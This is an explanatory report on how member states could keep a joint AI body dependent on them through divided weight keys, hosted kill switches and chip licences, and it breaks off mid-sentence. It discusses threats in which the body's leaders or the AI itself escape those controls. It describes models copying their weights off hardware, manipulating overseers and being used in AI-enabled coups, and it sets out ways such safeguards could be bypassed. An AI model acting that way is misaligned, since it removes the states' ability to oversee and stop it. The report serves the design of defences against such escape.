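# Shared custody of AI weights and compute as a way to keep a joint AI body dependent on its member states

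## What is being proposed, and whom is it meant to restrain?

A joint AI body is an organisation that several states set up to develop or run frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day). None exists yet. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several designs, often modelled on an older international venture such as the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite operator Intelsat. In a few of these designs, the founding states keep control of something the body needs to run its own AI. Each state might hold part of a key that unlocks the system, or a switch that turns off the computers. The body could then do little with its best models unless enough members cooperated.

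An AI model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both need compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) reports that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and that by 2030 a training run could take 10,000 times more again, on tens of millions of chips drawing five gigawatts. Nobody could hide an installation of that size, but the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model.

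Most international organisations stay dependent on their members without anyone designing them that way. They rely on contributions, occupy premises on some state's soil, and employ people who can resign and whom governments can pressure. One example is Intelsat, which the US, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own and manage a worldwide system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recounts that the US could have paid for the system and built it alone. But satellites need ground stations, and other countries had either to build these or to let Americans build them. So the US needed their consent, whatever the founding agreement said.

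An organisation with very capable AI might shed ties of this kind one by one. AI systems could do its staff's work, so resignations would matter less, and selling the systems' services might bring in more than the members' dues. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators rely on other people today, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. AI that could fill those posts would remove that need.

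Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes the argument furthest. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Whoever builds it first has to decide which principles it should follow, and by default the project's governing board would have the final say. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm the other powers, and so become a de facto world government. Forethought calls this speculative and says its likelihood depends on how fast and how concentrated the jump in capability is. The less a project relied on outsiders, the more powerful it would also be after that jump. In one respect, Forethought worries more about a consortium of states than about a single government, because a consortium would have more hard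 power, could include the entire semiconductor supply chain, and would leave fewer adversaries outside to threaten it. If outsiders cannot check a joint body, its own members have to, and they need the means to do so.

Engineered dependence means designing the body so that it cannot act without something its member states keep supplying or can withhold. It comes in three forms. With divided keys, the body stores its weights in encrypted form, and secret sharing splits the decryption key so that a set number of states must combine their shares to recover it. With hosted compute, several members have the data centres on their territory and can cut the power or use a kill switch, which stops the equipment only when someone activates it. With operating licences, each chip needs a signed permission that expires, and the chip stops if no new one arrives. The hardware for this last form is the least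 mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals for controlling compute all depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the standard governance would require, including on-chip metering and enforcement built into hardware.

### Intelsat for AGI

The fullest proposal to combine such devices is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill sets out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He mainly wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI development, at least for a time, so that the developer can slow down or pause when necessary, and to prevent the leading country from becoming a dictatorship through the power of its AI. Political feasibility is also a top priority for him, which in practice means terms the US would accept.

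Nine states would found the project. Five of them (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because chip production depends on them, which gives them bargaining power. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part later. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would develop the AI under contract.

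Votes are allocated by equity, of which the US gets 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, roughly those that refrain from training their own frontier models, and the remaining 23% is for sale to states and private investors, though only states may vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the US has by itself. Major decisions, such as what principles the AI should follow, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The voting rules are modeled on early Intelsat, where the US began with 60.1% of the votes but needed a further 12.5% from other members for fourteen kinds of important decision. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview of the research around the plan, describes a bargain in which other countries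 get meaningful influence over a small number of questions and the US runs the project day to day.

Voting rules would not restrain the US if it chose to ignore them, so MacAskill adds physical and cryptographic safeguards. Half of the data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leadership of every founder would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key. Decryption would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so any four could block it. The US would have more than half of the votes but, if all parts count equally, only one ninth of the key, and six of its partners could unlock the weights without it.

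MacAskill justifies both devices as guards against defection by the US. In both cases, his example is the US taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. He does not present either device as a restraint on the project itself. His emphasis is understandable, because his plan makes the US the most obvious potential defector. It would have half of the machines on its soil, a standing majority and its own firms as the likely contractors. But a device that stops one member from seizing the body's AI does not necessarily restrain the body. If six founders have released the key for a purpose they all approve of, and the model is running, the project's management already has what a defecting US would have to seize.

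MacAskill thinks that the US plausibly would not accept foreign leaders holding switches that could shut down its data centres. In a footnote he gives a milder variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of all the project's chips and could destroy its own at any time if it thought that other countries were breaking the agreement. If any one leader's switch can stop every data centre, New Zealand can halt the whole project. Under the variant, no single founder could do that. New Zealand could leave and destroy its own small share of the chips, but a founder that owned half of them could carry on with its half.

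The plain-English draft of the founding treaty in the note's appendix doesn't mention keys or switches, and its clauses on compute, weights and model security give no member state control over a running model. The draft places half the compute on US territory and half on the territory of one or more founding members. It lists the release of weights among the major decisions. It also requires "secure" models, defined as models that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack, or realistically alter into unsafe ones.

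The draft is looser on voting, too. It still requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions, but no longer the agreement of two thirds of the founders. How much this restrains the US depends on whether equity without a vote counts toward the total. If it does, as the figure of 52% of votes suggests, the US needs almost all of the other founders' 15%, or votes that other states have bought. If it doesn't, and companies, which get no vote, have bought all of the 23% on offer, the US holds 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and can pass major decisions alone.

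The treaty is only a sketch, so it would be unfair to make too much of its gaps. MacAskill says that the specifics are almost certainly off, that he has become more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote it, and that he does not plan to take it further. States could put technical safeguards in an annex, but the treaty as sketched has no clause that a founding state could cite if it found that its switch no longer worked.

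The arrangement is also meant to be temporary, with definitive terms to follow within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent. When its members renegotiated, the US lost the management of the system and accepted a cap of 40% on its votes. But Intelsat still needed ground stations in other countries, whereas a project that already had AGI would need much less from its members when they renegotiated, unless they had kept control of something it needed.

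### Centralised projects without shared custody

Putting AI development in a single facility does not by itself make the body that runs it dependent on its member states. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed one facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would outlaw training runs above a set amount of compute everywhere else, require cloud providers to block them, and restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The facility would be on a neutral site, cut off from the internet and protected by biometric locks and patrols. Its scientists would be vetted, and each would see only part of the work.

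All of this protects the AI against thieves, spies and careless employees. Member states would share in the benefits and police the moratorium, but they would hold no part of a key and no switch. MAGIC's researchers are supposed to stop building a system when they cannot show that it is safe, but the consortium itself decides whether to stop. The neutral site addresses part of MacAskill's worry, because no great power would have the machines on its soil, but it would not restrain the consortium's own managers if they preferred to continue. In 2023, Miotti and two co-authors wrote that absolute prohibition was not their aim. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) called on governments to prohibit superintelligence.

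The problem is easier with one owner, as in a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) supposes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, and works out who could stop it. Any member of the technical staff could pause a training run for a short time. Longer pauses would need approval from further up, and a board of technical experts would decide whether to resume. The President could order an immediate halt without anyone else's approval, but the order would have to go through a designated person inside, because the data centres would be cut off from outside networks for security and so could not have a remote shutdown device. While on duty, this person would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.

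The point about remote shutdown poses a problem for Intelsat for AGI. If good security means a data centre that no outside signal can reach, a switch in Tokyo or The Hague cannot shut it down. Each founder would need either a trusted person on site or a connection that an intruder could also use.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the government to prepare for an "internal coup", in which a group within the project uses its AI to grab power. She mentions emergency shutdown and military intervention as remedies. A single state can send its own soldiers to its own data centre, but nine states with sites in several countries would first have to agree whose soldiers to send, and the host country would have to let them in. She treats the wider danger of concentrated power as serious but outside the scope of her paper. She discusses chip licences only as a way to verify agreements with other countries,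 not for restraining the project that builds the AI.

Kill switches also appear in a plan with no joint body. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, the US and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040, under an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. According to a summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would hold kill switches that would destroy its rival's new compute if the deal broke down. The holder and the target of each switch are separate states that already distrust each other, so both have strong reason to keep watch. Members of a common project have less reason to do so, since they share in what it produces.

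In Belfield's plan for a US-led partnership of allied states and companies, member states would depend on the partnership rather than the reverse, because their main incentive to take part is access to advanced chips. That dependence may keep them from leaving, but it gives them no means of stopping what the partnership does, and it could make them slower to object.

### Host state, leadership and AI

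"Defection" can mean several things, and the devices do not protect against them equally well. MacAskill has in mind defection by the host state, which has police, soldiers and legal authority over the site and can turn disloyal without any help from AI. It can lock out foreign officials, dismantle their switches and order local staff to carry on. It cannot easily reach key shares or data centres that its partners keep on their own soil. It would also have trouble seizing a large installation in secret.

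The leadership of the body is a different adversary. It might be the director and a few senior managers, or the executives of the company that does the work. AI-enabled coups lists the leaders of frontier AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, among the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. The paper is concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The body's leaders would already have authorised access, technical staff and a plausible reason for each request they sent to the member states. They could also use the body's AI against the states' own defences. MacAskill's draft treaty contains one provision aimed at this danger, which is that the principles guiding the AI should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. This provision governs how developers train the model,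 so it offers no protection if the training fails or if someone secretly trains a different loyalty into it. Where the US holds a majority and runs daily business, the host and the leadership may also be largely the same people, and the most dangerous case is probably the one in which they act together.

Another possible adversary is the AI itself, acting against the wishes of both the leadership and the states. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a model that copies its weights off the developer's hardware before training has finished, or that manipulates its overseers. In this case the managers are potential allies of the member states, so it is worth giving them a switch, although they may also be the first people the AI deceives. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on superintelligence, concedes that even a perfectly aligned system far beyond human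 understanding might be beyond human control. The statement is not neutral evidence, because OpenAI is a developer arguing for rules that would also bind its competitors, but the concession does not flatter its own product. Divided keys are of limited use against such an AI, because a model that is already running does not need anyone to decrypt it. The states' switches also cannot reach a copy on machines elsewhere.

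Whether a safeguard works against any of the three depends first on whether the body can act without the states' consent. A voting rule cannot stop it from doing so, because a body that ignores a vote still has its machines. A key also fails if the body has kept an unlocked copy of the weights.

How long unauthorised use lasts matters almost as much. Perhaps no arrangement could prevent a few hours of it, and a few hours might not do much harm. But in a few months a capable body could train a replacement model or obtain chips that nobody else controls, and the states would then permanently lose their hold over it. A device that is adequate against a body that needs a year to replace what the states withhold can therefore be useless against one that needs a week.

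The states also have to notice that something is wrong. A state that suspects nothing won't use a kill switch, and it will go on supplying its key share or signing the next licence. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that in an AI data centre they would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and the members of a joint body would be trying to monitor its models from further away than OpenAI is from its own.

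## How can the key to a model's weights be divided among states?

A state can have some control over a model without storing any of its weights if the weights are encrypted and the states divide the key among themselves. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. The body can encrypt the whole file with a cipher such as AES, the US government's encryption standard, using a key of only 256 bits, which is a number of at most 78 digits. The encrypted file is useless without the key, so it matters much less where the file is stored or who has copies.

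The states need to divide the key so that some chosen number of them can recover it together, while any smaller number know no more about it than an outsider does. Cutting the key into pieces does not achieve this. If nine states each held a ninth of a 256-bit key, losing one piece would leave the key incomplete, and eight states acting together would lack only about 28 bits. An ordinary computer could try the few hundred million possibilities for those bits in minutes.

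Padlocks can divide access among states, but only clumsily. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. They need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys, because every possible group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. By the same reasoning, Intelsat for AGI's threshold of six founders out of nine would take 126 locks and 56 keys per founder. Shamir's own method uses algebra instead of locks.

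### Shamir's scheme

Two points fix a straight line and three fix a parabola. In general, k points fix a polynomial whose highest power of x is k − 1. With one point fewer, the curve could still cross the vertical axis anywhere. Shamir puts the secret at that crossing and gives each holder one point elsewhere on the curve.

Suppose that any three holders should be able to recover the secret. The dealer, meaning whoever does the dividing, first picks a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders. All arithmetic is then modulo that prime, so only the remainder after dividing by it counts. An AES key would need a prime of more than 256 bits, but 17 will do for an example. If the secret is 7, the dealer makes 7 the constant term of a polynomial and draws the other two coefficients at random. Say they come out as 3 and 5:

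f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

The first holder receives 15, the value of f(1). The second receives 16, the remainder from f(2) = 33, and the third receives 10, the remainder from f(3) = 61. A fourth would receive 14 and a fifth 11. The dealer then destroys the polynomial.

The secret is f(0), and holders 1, 2 and 3 can calculate it from their shares:

f(0) = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7

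The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which holders take part, so they don't need to be secret. Holders 1, 2 and 4 would instead use 14, −2 and 6 and get 262, which also leaves a remainder of 7.

If only holders 1 and 2 pool their shares, they know the secret equals 3·15 − 3·16 + f(3), or f(3) − 3, but they don't know f(3). If it is 10, the secret is 7, and if it is 4, the secret is 1. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one value of the missing share. The dealer drew the coefficients at random, so all 17 are equally likely and the two holders have learned nothing about the secret.

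This guarantee does not depend on any calculation being hard. Even with AI far better at mathematics than any person, a body holding five of the six shares it needed would get no closer to the key, however long it tried. There is no such proof for AES. People trust it because attempts to break it have failed for decades, and most of the refinements described below also assume that certain problems are too hard to solve.

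Shamir's scheme has several other properties that would suit an organisation of states. Each share is no longer than the secret. A dealer who has kept the polynomial can make a share for a new member without changing anyone else's. Some holders can also have more shares than others. In Shamir's example, signing a company's cheque takes three shares. The president has three, each vice-president has two and each executive has one. A joint AI body could likewise give the US more shares than New Zealand.

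The scheme also tolerates lost shares. If the number of shares is 2k − 1, where k is the threshold, the key survives the destruction of k − 1 of them, and a thief who then steals k − 1 of the remaining k still cannot reconstruct it. For nine founders, that means a threshold of five, and the key survives the loss of four shares. At MacAskill's threshold of six, it survives the loss of only three.

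Removing a holder is harder. Shamir notes that a share is deleted only when the departing holder makes it inaccessible even to himself, and nobody can check that a state has destroyed every copy of its share, a 78-digit number.

### Doing without a trusted dealer

The basic scheme needs an honest dealer. In a joint AI body, the natural candidates would be the body's own engineers or the host state's, but these are the people the other members want to restrain.

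A dishonest dealer could hand out bad shares. If holder 3 receives 11 instead of 10, the three holders compute 8 instead of 7, and they find out only when they try to open the file. Verifiable secret sharing lets them check their shares in advance. In a common version, the dealer picks a public number g and publishes g raised to the power of each coefficient, here g⁷, g³ and g⁵. The dealer picks g from a system of numbers in which its powers repeat every 17 steps, so the exponents follow the same arithmetic as the shares. Holder 2, whose share is 16, checks that g¹⁶ equals g⁷ · (g³)² · (g⁵)⁴. It does, because 7 + 6 + 20 is 33, which leaves 16 after subtracting 17. Anyone can get from g⁷ back to 7 when the numbers are this small, but with numbers hundreds of digits long nobody knows how to do it on an ordinary computer. The check therefore weakens the original guarantee of secrecy, because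 g raised to the power of the secret is now public, and a mathematical breakthrough or a large quantum computer could recover the secret from it.

With verifiable sharing, the dealer can still keep a copy of the key. Distributed key generation prevents this because it has no single dealer. Each state picks a random number and deals shares of it to all the others, then adds up the shares it has received. These totals are shares of the key, which is the sum of all the random numbers. If three states pick 4, 9 and 11, the key is 24, or 7 modulo 17, but each state knows only its own number.

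Software for dividing a secret key among several parties exists. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes how several sites fit a statistical model to lymphoma data without showing each other their records. The sites take turns adding to a joint public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data, and each keeps its own share of the matching secret key. Every site must do part of the decryption before anyone can read a result. The model's coefficients matched those from an unencrypted calculation to within 1.73 × 10⁻¹².

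A joint public key would let the body encrypt its weights without being able to decrypt them. The body would encrypt the weights with a new AES key, encrypt that key with the states' public key, and delete the unencrypted copy of the key. The states would have to take the deletion on trust or verify it by inspection.

Shares also become less safe with age. A spy might copy one state's share this year and another's three years later, until he has enough to recover the key. To prevent this, the holders can periodically add shares of zero to their own. In the example, the polynomial 2x + 4x² has no constant term and gives the three holders 6, 3 and 8 to add. Their new shares are 4, 2 and 1, and 3·4 − 3·2 + 1 is still 7. A spy with the first holder's old share and the other two new ones would compute 3·15 − 3·2 + 1 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 6 instead of 7.

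Shamir proposed refreshing the shares frequently, which also deals with departing members, since a departing state's old share can't be combined with the others' new shares. But the remaining states have to delete their old shares. If enough old shares survive, their holders can still combine them to recover the key, even after later refreshes.

### Using a key without assembling it

Shamir's cheque-signing machine reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the company's signature key, signs, and destroys its copy of the key. He points out that the machine holds no secrets when idle, so it needs no protection against inspection. While it is signing, however, it has the whole key, and the executives have to trust it to destroy its copy afterwards. In later threshold schemes, the holders use the key without ever assembling it, because a single party with access to the whole key is a point of failure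 for the system, as Brandão and Peralta (2026) explain in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*.

The calculation is the one that recovers the secret, moved into the exponents. In several public-key systems, the central step of decrypting a message c is to raise c to the power of the secret key. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can each raise c to the power of their own share and publish only the results, c¹⁵, c¹⁶ and c¹⁰. Anyone can then combine these partial decryptions:

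(c¹⁵)³ · (c¹⁶)⁻³ · c¹⁰ = c⁷

The holders have used the key, 7, without anyone seeing it. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) discusses the same arrangement for adding up confidential figures from a network of industrial plants, with a threshold that can be as high as the number of plants.

Digital signatures can work in much the same way, with several states each contributing a part and the parts combining into one signature. Where the ordinary scheme is already a standard, Brandão and Peralta require the output of its threshold version to be interchangeable with the ordinary output. A computer could then check the signature without special software or a list of who took part.

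No official standard for any of this exists yet. NIST, the US standards agency, has published reports and other documents on the subject since 2019, and it released Brandão and Peralta's call for proposals on 20 January 2026. Teams that answer the call must first present a preview. NIST lists 60 previews, with the last round of talks in October 2026, but has yet to confirm when the full packages of specifications, code and test results are due. Public analysis will follow, then a report that may recommend further steps, so a standard is probably years away. Most of the previews concern signatures and public-key methods. Only three deal with the kind of cipher that would encrypt the weights themselves, two of them with AES. This shortage matters less because the states need to jointly decrypt only the short AES key, rather than the weights.

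The call requires teams to prove that their schemes are secure against participants who actively cheat. For security against an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt as the protocol unfolds, it requires only a technical argument. A body with capable AI that wanted to obtain its members' shares would presumably be this second kind of attacker, which is harder to defend against.

### The internet's root key

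The internet's domain name system has regularly used a divided key for years. The system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let a computer check that a translation is genuine. Each signature depends on one higher up, with a single root key at the top. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names, looks after this key through its IANA department. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet in person and use it to sign the working keys with which the company Verisign signs the top-level directory.

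IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to activate the hardware that holds the root key. The officers must come from separate organisations that are not affiliated with ICANN, PTI (the ICANN affiliate that carries out the work) or Verisign. According to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, recovering certain master material after a disaster requires five of seven holders of recovery shares, who are a separate group from the officers.

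CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes the ceremonies at which the DNS root key is used. The key is stored in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use a key internally without revealing it. The modules are kept in safes inside locked rooms. Participants follow a step-by-step script to remove and activate them, and witnesses initial each step and record the time. The laptop that controls the process starts from a DVD, so nobody can alter its operating system between ceremonies. IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure v3.7* lists separate roles for the ceremony administrator, the people who open the safes, the system administrator, and witnesses from inside and outside the organisation.

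This threshold rule works differently from Shamir's scheme. During normal operation, each module contains the entire root key, and three officers are needed because the module is built to require them. The officers' smart cards stay on site in safe deposit boxes. Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony* explains that each box needs two keys, one held by the officer and the other by the ceremony administrator. An operator willing to force open the boxes would find the cards on its own premises. Both sites are in the United States, one in Virginia and one in California.

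These choices make sense for ICANN, which needs to guard against a rogue employee and to convince the world that nothing improper has happened. Witnesses and scripts serve that purpose well, but they would do less to restrain an organisation that no longer cared about being seen to break the rules. States that wanted a hold over a joint AI body would have to keep their shares of the key in their own countries.

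The ceremonies also show how much upkeep a divided key needs. The log in IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the organisers replaced two recovery-share holders and reissued the recovery cards in April 2024, then replaced one officer that October and two more in February 2025. Replacing the root key itself is running about five years late. According to slides from NOG.FI, the Finnish network operators' group, preparations began in 2020 for a change in 2021, but the pandemic kept the key-holders from travelling. Face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022. The organisers generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware was reaching the end of its life. They generated another in 2024 and scheduled its first use for 11 October 2026.

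The internet continued to work with the old key in the meantime. Delays are tolerable for the root key because people rarely use it, but a data centre running a model restarts machines all the time, and each restarted machine has to load the weights again. Either the key-holders' computers would have to approve requests to unlock the weights automatically, or the body would have to keep an unlocked copy available.

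### The IACR election of 2025

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a scholarly society for cryptographers, held an election for directors and officers using Helios, an online system that encrypts each ballot. Three members of the election committee acted as trustees, and each held part of the key for decrypting the result. All three had to take part, so that no two of them could read individual votes or learn the outcome by themselves.

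IACR (2025) scheduled voting from 13 October to 14 November. Two trustees then uploaded their parts of the decryption, but the third had irretrievably lost his private key, in what IACR described as an honest mistake. Nobody could count the ballots, although they were intact. On 21 November the association voided the election and started a new one with the same candidates and a deadline of 20 December. It also announced that any two of the three trustees would now be enough to decrypt the result, and that all three would receive a written procedure.

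Nobody attacked the system and it worked as designed, but experts in the field still lost the result because one person mislaid a key. The new rule fixes that problem but protects the votes less, since any two trustees can now read them without the third.

The members could vote again after a month's delay, but a joint AI body that lost too many shares of its key would lose a model that may have cost billions to train. Its managers would therefore have a legitimate reason to keep a spare key, or an unencrypted copy of the weights in a vault, and governments that had paid for the training might well agree. States that want the body to stay dependent on them would have to forbid such copies and rely on spare shares they hold themselves. They would then have to accept either a lower threshold for reconstructing the key or a greater risk of losing the model.

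### After the first decryption

All of these methods protect weights in storage, but a machine needs the weights in usable form to run the model. If the states send in their shares and the machine rebuilds the key, whoever controls the machine can copy the key. Threshold decryption does not solve this, because the states would be decrypting the AES key, and the machine would still end up with the whole key. The states could instead jointly decrypt the weights with a threshold version of AES. Nobody would then see any key, but the machine's operator could still copy the decrypted weights.

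A hardware security module avoids the difficulty for the root key because it signs inside the device and outputs only the signature. Signing is a small calculation, but a frontier model needs racks of specialised chips working together, so no such module could run one.

The body may be able to copy the weights before they are ever encrypted, because training produces them unencrypted on machines that the body or its contractor operates. The key-holders gain control only when somebody encrypts the weights and deletes the original, and an engineer who keeps an unencrypted copy bypasses the scheme. Inspectors could watch the encryption, but they could hardly prove that no other copy existed.

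A divided key still prevents a thief who steals a disk from reading the weights. It also protects a finished model that the members have agreed not to use yet, provided that no stray copy survives from training. If the US seized the data centres, as MacAskill fears, soldiers would find only encrypted files if the staff had switched off the machines first, but they would find the weights in memory if the model was still running.

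The root key and the IACR's election key differ in how long the holders' consent matters. Each root-key ceremony produces signatures for only one quarter, so the organisers have to go back to the officers for more. The election trustees had to be asked only once, and after a successful count they could not have made the result secret again. Weights are like the election result. A state can keep the model locked by refusing the first request for its share, but if it agrees and someone copies the weights, refusing later requests has no effect.

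## Can states keep their hold on the weights while the model is running?

States could keep their hold after the first decryption if the model could run without any one party ever having all the weights in usable form. Researchers have tried giving each party a different part of the model, and computing on weights that no machine can read. Chipmakers offer a sealed area of the chip that even the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to see into. With any of these methods, the body would need the states' help every time it used the model, or at least every time it restarted a machine.

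### Giving each state a part of the model

A neural network arranges its weights in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before it, combines them using its own weights, and passes a new list to the next. Anyone who lacks one layer's weights has a broken model, because the later layers get no usable input.

Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) suggested in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* that several parties could share control of a model by each keeping some of its layers. In their example, Alice has the first layer and Bob has the rest. Alice runs an input through her layer and sends the activations to Bob, who runs them through his layers to get the answer. During training, Bob also calculates how far off the answer was and sends corrections back to Alice, and each of them adjusts their own weights. The complete model never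 exists in one place, even when training ends, so there is no unencrypted original for an engineer to copy. The method also adds little overhead, because the parties do the same arithmetic as before and only have to send each other messages.

The weakness is that Bob can train a replacement for Alice's layer, and he starts with a model that is almost complete. Martic and colleagues call this model completion. They measure its hardness as a ratio, using the fastest retraining method available:

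hardness = expected cost of reaching a level of performance by retraining ÷ cost of reaching the same level in the original training

Bob can always retrain from scratch, so the hardness is never more than 1. If the original training took 100 days and he can restore full performance in 40, the hardness is 0.4.

To estimate it, the researchers trained a model, replaced the weights of one layer or block with random numbers, and counted how many training steps it took to recover. They assumed an attacker who had everything, including all the training data, except the missing weights. They tried retraining the whole model and retraining only the missing weights. They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tested three agents that learn by trial and error: A3C and Rainbow on Atari video games, and IMPALA on the 3D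 tasks of DeepMind Lab.

Fully restoring the image classifiers took about 35% of the original training for ResNet50 and 39% to 44% for AlexNet, depending on the layer. IMPALA took 39% to 51%, and A3C took 11% to 66% with the less demanding of the two methods. Rainbow took about 70% if the attacker had to collect new experience by playing, but 39% to 52% if the attacker still had a record of the trained agent's last million moves. A body that had been operating a model would presumably have plenty of such records.

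In some cases, an attacker who accepts slightly lower performance needs far fewer resources to restore a model. Recovering 90% of what training had achieved in ResNet50 took between 2% and 15% of the resources originally needed to reach that level. But IMPALA was about as hard to restore partially as fully.

The number of missing weights made little difference to how hard they were to replace. A3C's first layer contains less than 1% of the model's weights and one of its later layers contains 93%, yet the small layer was twice as hard to replace. When the researchers made every layer of AlexNet 50% larger or smaller, they found no significant change in difficulty. The type of layer and its place in the network mattered more. This is a problem for an organisation that allocates control by equity, because a state that holds 15% of the weights doesn't have 15% of the control. Giving each state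 a few weights from every layer wouldn't help either. Martic and colleagues expect a model split this way to be easy to complete, because a common training technique already teaches networks to cope with the random loss of some of their weights.

Needing 40% of the original training compute to replace a missing part might deter a thief, but a joint AI body would already own the machines that trained the model. If training took 100 days, the body could have a replacement in 40, or sooner if it had bought better chips in the meantime. The figures are also upper bounds, because the researchers tried only a few retraining methods and thought that much faster ones likely exist. Their largest network had about 55 million weights, roughly 18,000 times fewer than a trillion-weight model, and it is uncertain whether the ratios hold at that scale.

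Bob has another shortcut, which Martic and colleagues mention but did not test. Every time he and Alice run the model, he sees the output of her layer, and if he supplied the input, he knows that too. With enough of these pairs, he can train a copy of her layer directly. If the layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights, he can calculate the weights exactly from as many independent examples as the layer has inputs. A state that held a long run of layers would be harder to imitate than one that held a single layer, but the body would still collect examples through normal use of the model.

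Splitting by layers also gives every state a veto, because the model needs all of its parts. Letting any six of nine founders run it would require giving copies of each part to several states. As with Shamir's padlocks, the model would have to be split into 126 parts, with each state holding 56. Any five states acting together would lack exactly one part, which they could try to retrain.

### Parts that go out of date

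If the parts never change, a spy can collect them slowly, one state at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a commercial setting. The authors work at Pluralis Research, which wants large numbers of strangers to train a model together over the internet and share the income. Each participant's computer runs one stage, a block of consecutive layers. Anyone who assembled the full model could sell access to it on their own, and the others would never recover their costs. A patient cheat might assemble it by leaving and rejoining under new names until he had run every stage.

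Their remedy is to keep changing the weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying by 4 and the next begins by multiplying by 6, for a total of 24. The first stage picks a random number, say 2, and multiplies its weight by that number, while the second stage divides its own weight by the same number. The weights are now 8 and 3, which still multiply to 24. Next time the random number is 3, and the weights become 24 and 1. A thief who copied the first stage at the start and the second stage at the end would have 4 and 1, so the stolen model would multiply by 4 instead of 24.

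In a real model, the weights at each boundary form a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. One stage multiplies its matrix by a random square matrix T and the next multiplies by the inverse of T, which undoes it:

(V · T) · (T⁻¹ · U) = V · U

Here V is the last matrix of one stage and U is the first matrix of the next. Both stages then discard T. To fit together two parts copied at different times, a thief would need the product of all the random matrices used in between. For the larger of the two language models tested, that product has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or more than four million numbers. A participant learns the most recent matrix at its own boundary, which would be enough to bridge a single change, so newcomers have to wait for two changes before they get a stage.

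Long and colleagues tried this on two small language models of about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. After 10,000 changes, both models predicted text as well as before. At the lower numerical precision common in practice, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable, but storing a high-precision copy of the weights on disk solved that. With a change every 30 seconds, the method added 3% to the running time of the 1-billion-weight model and needed 10% more memory on the chip. Training took 1.6% longer. All the tests simulated the participants on a single machine, so delays across a real network could be larger.

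The researchers then simulated a theft. They took every stage of the 1-billion-weight model, but from different times, and trained the mismatched parts to work together. At first the combined model was no better than one with random weights. Bringing it to a reasonable standard took at least 60% of the training needed to reach that standard from scratch.

Whether 60% is enough depends on who the thief is. Long and colleagues think even 10% would be too much for the individuals and small groups they have in mind. A joint AI body could spend 100%, because it has already done so once.

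More seriously, the scheme assumes that an attacker controls only a small share of the computers. A thief needs all the stages within three consecutive changes. If he controls a share p of the computers, each stage runs in R copies, and there are S stages, his chance of this in any given three is

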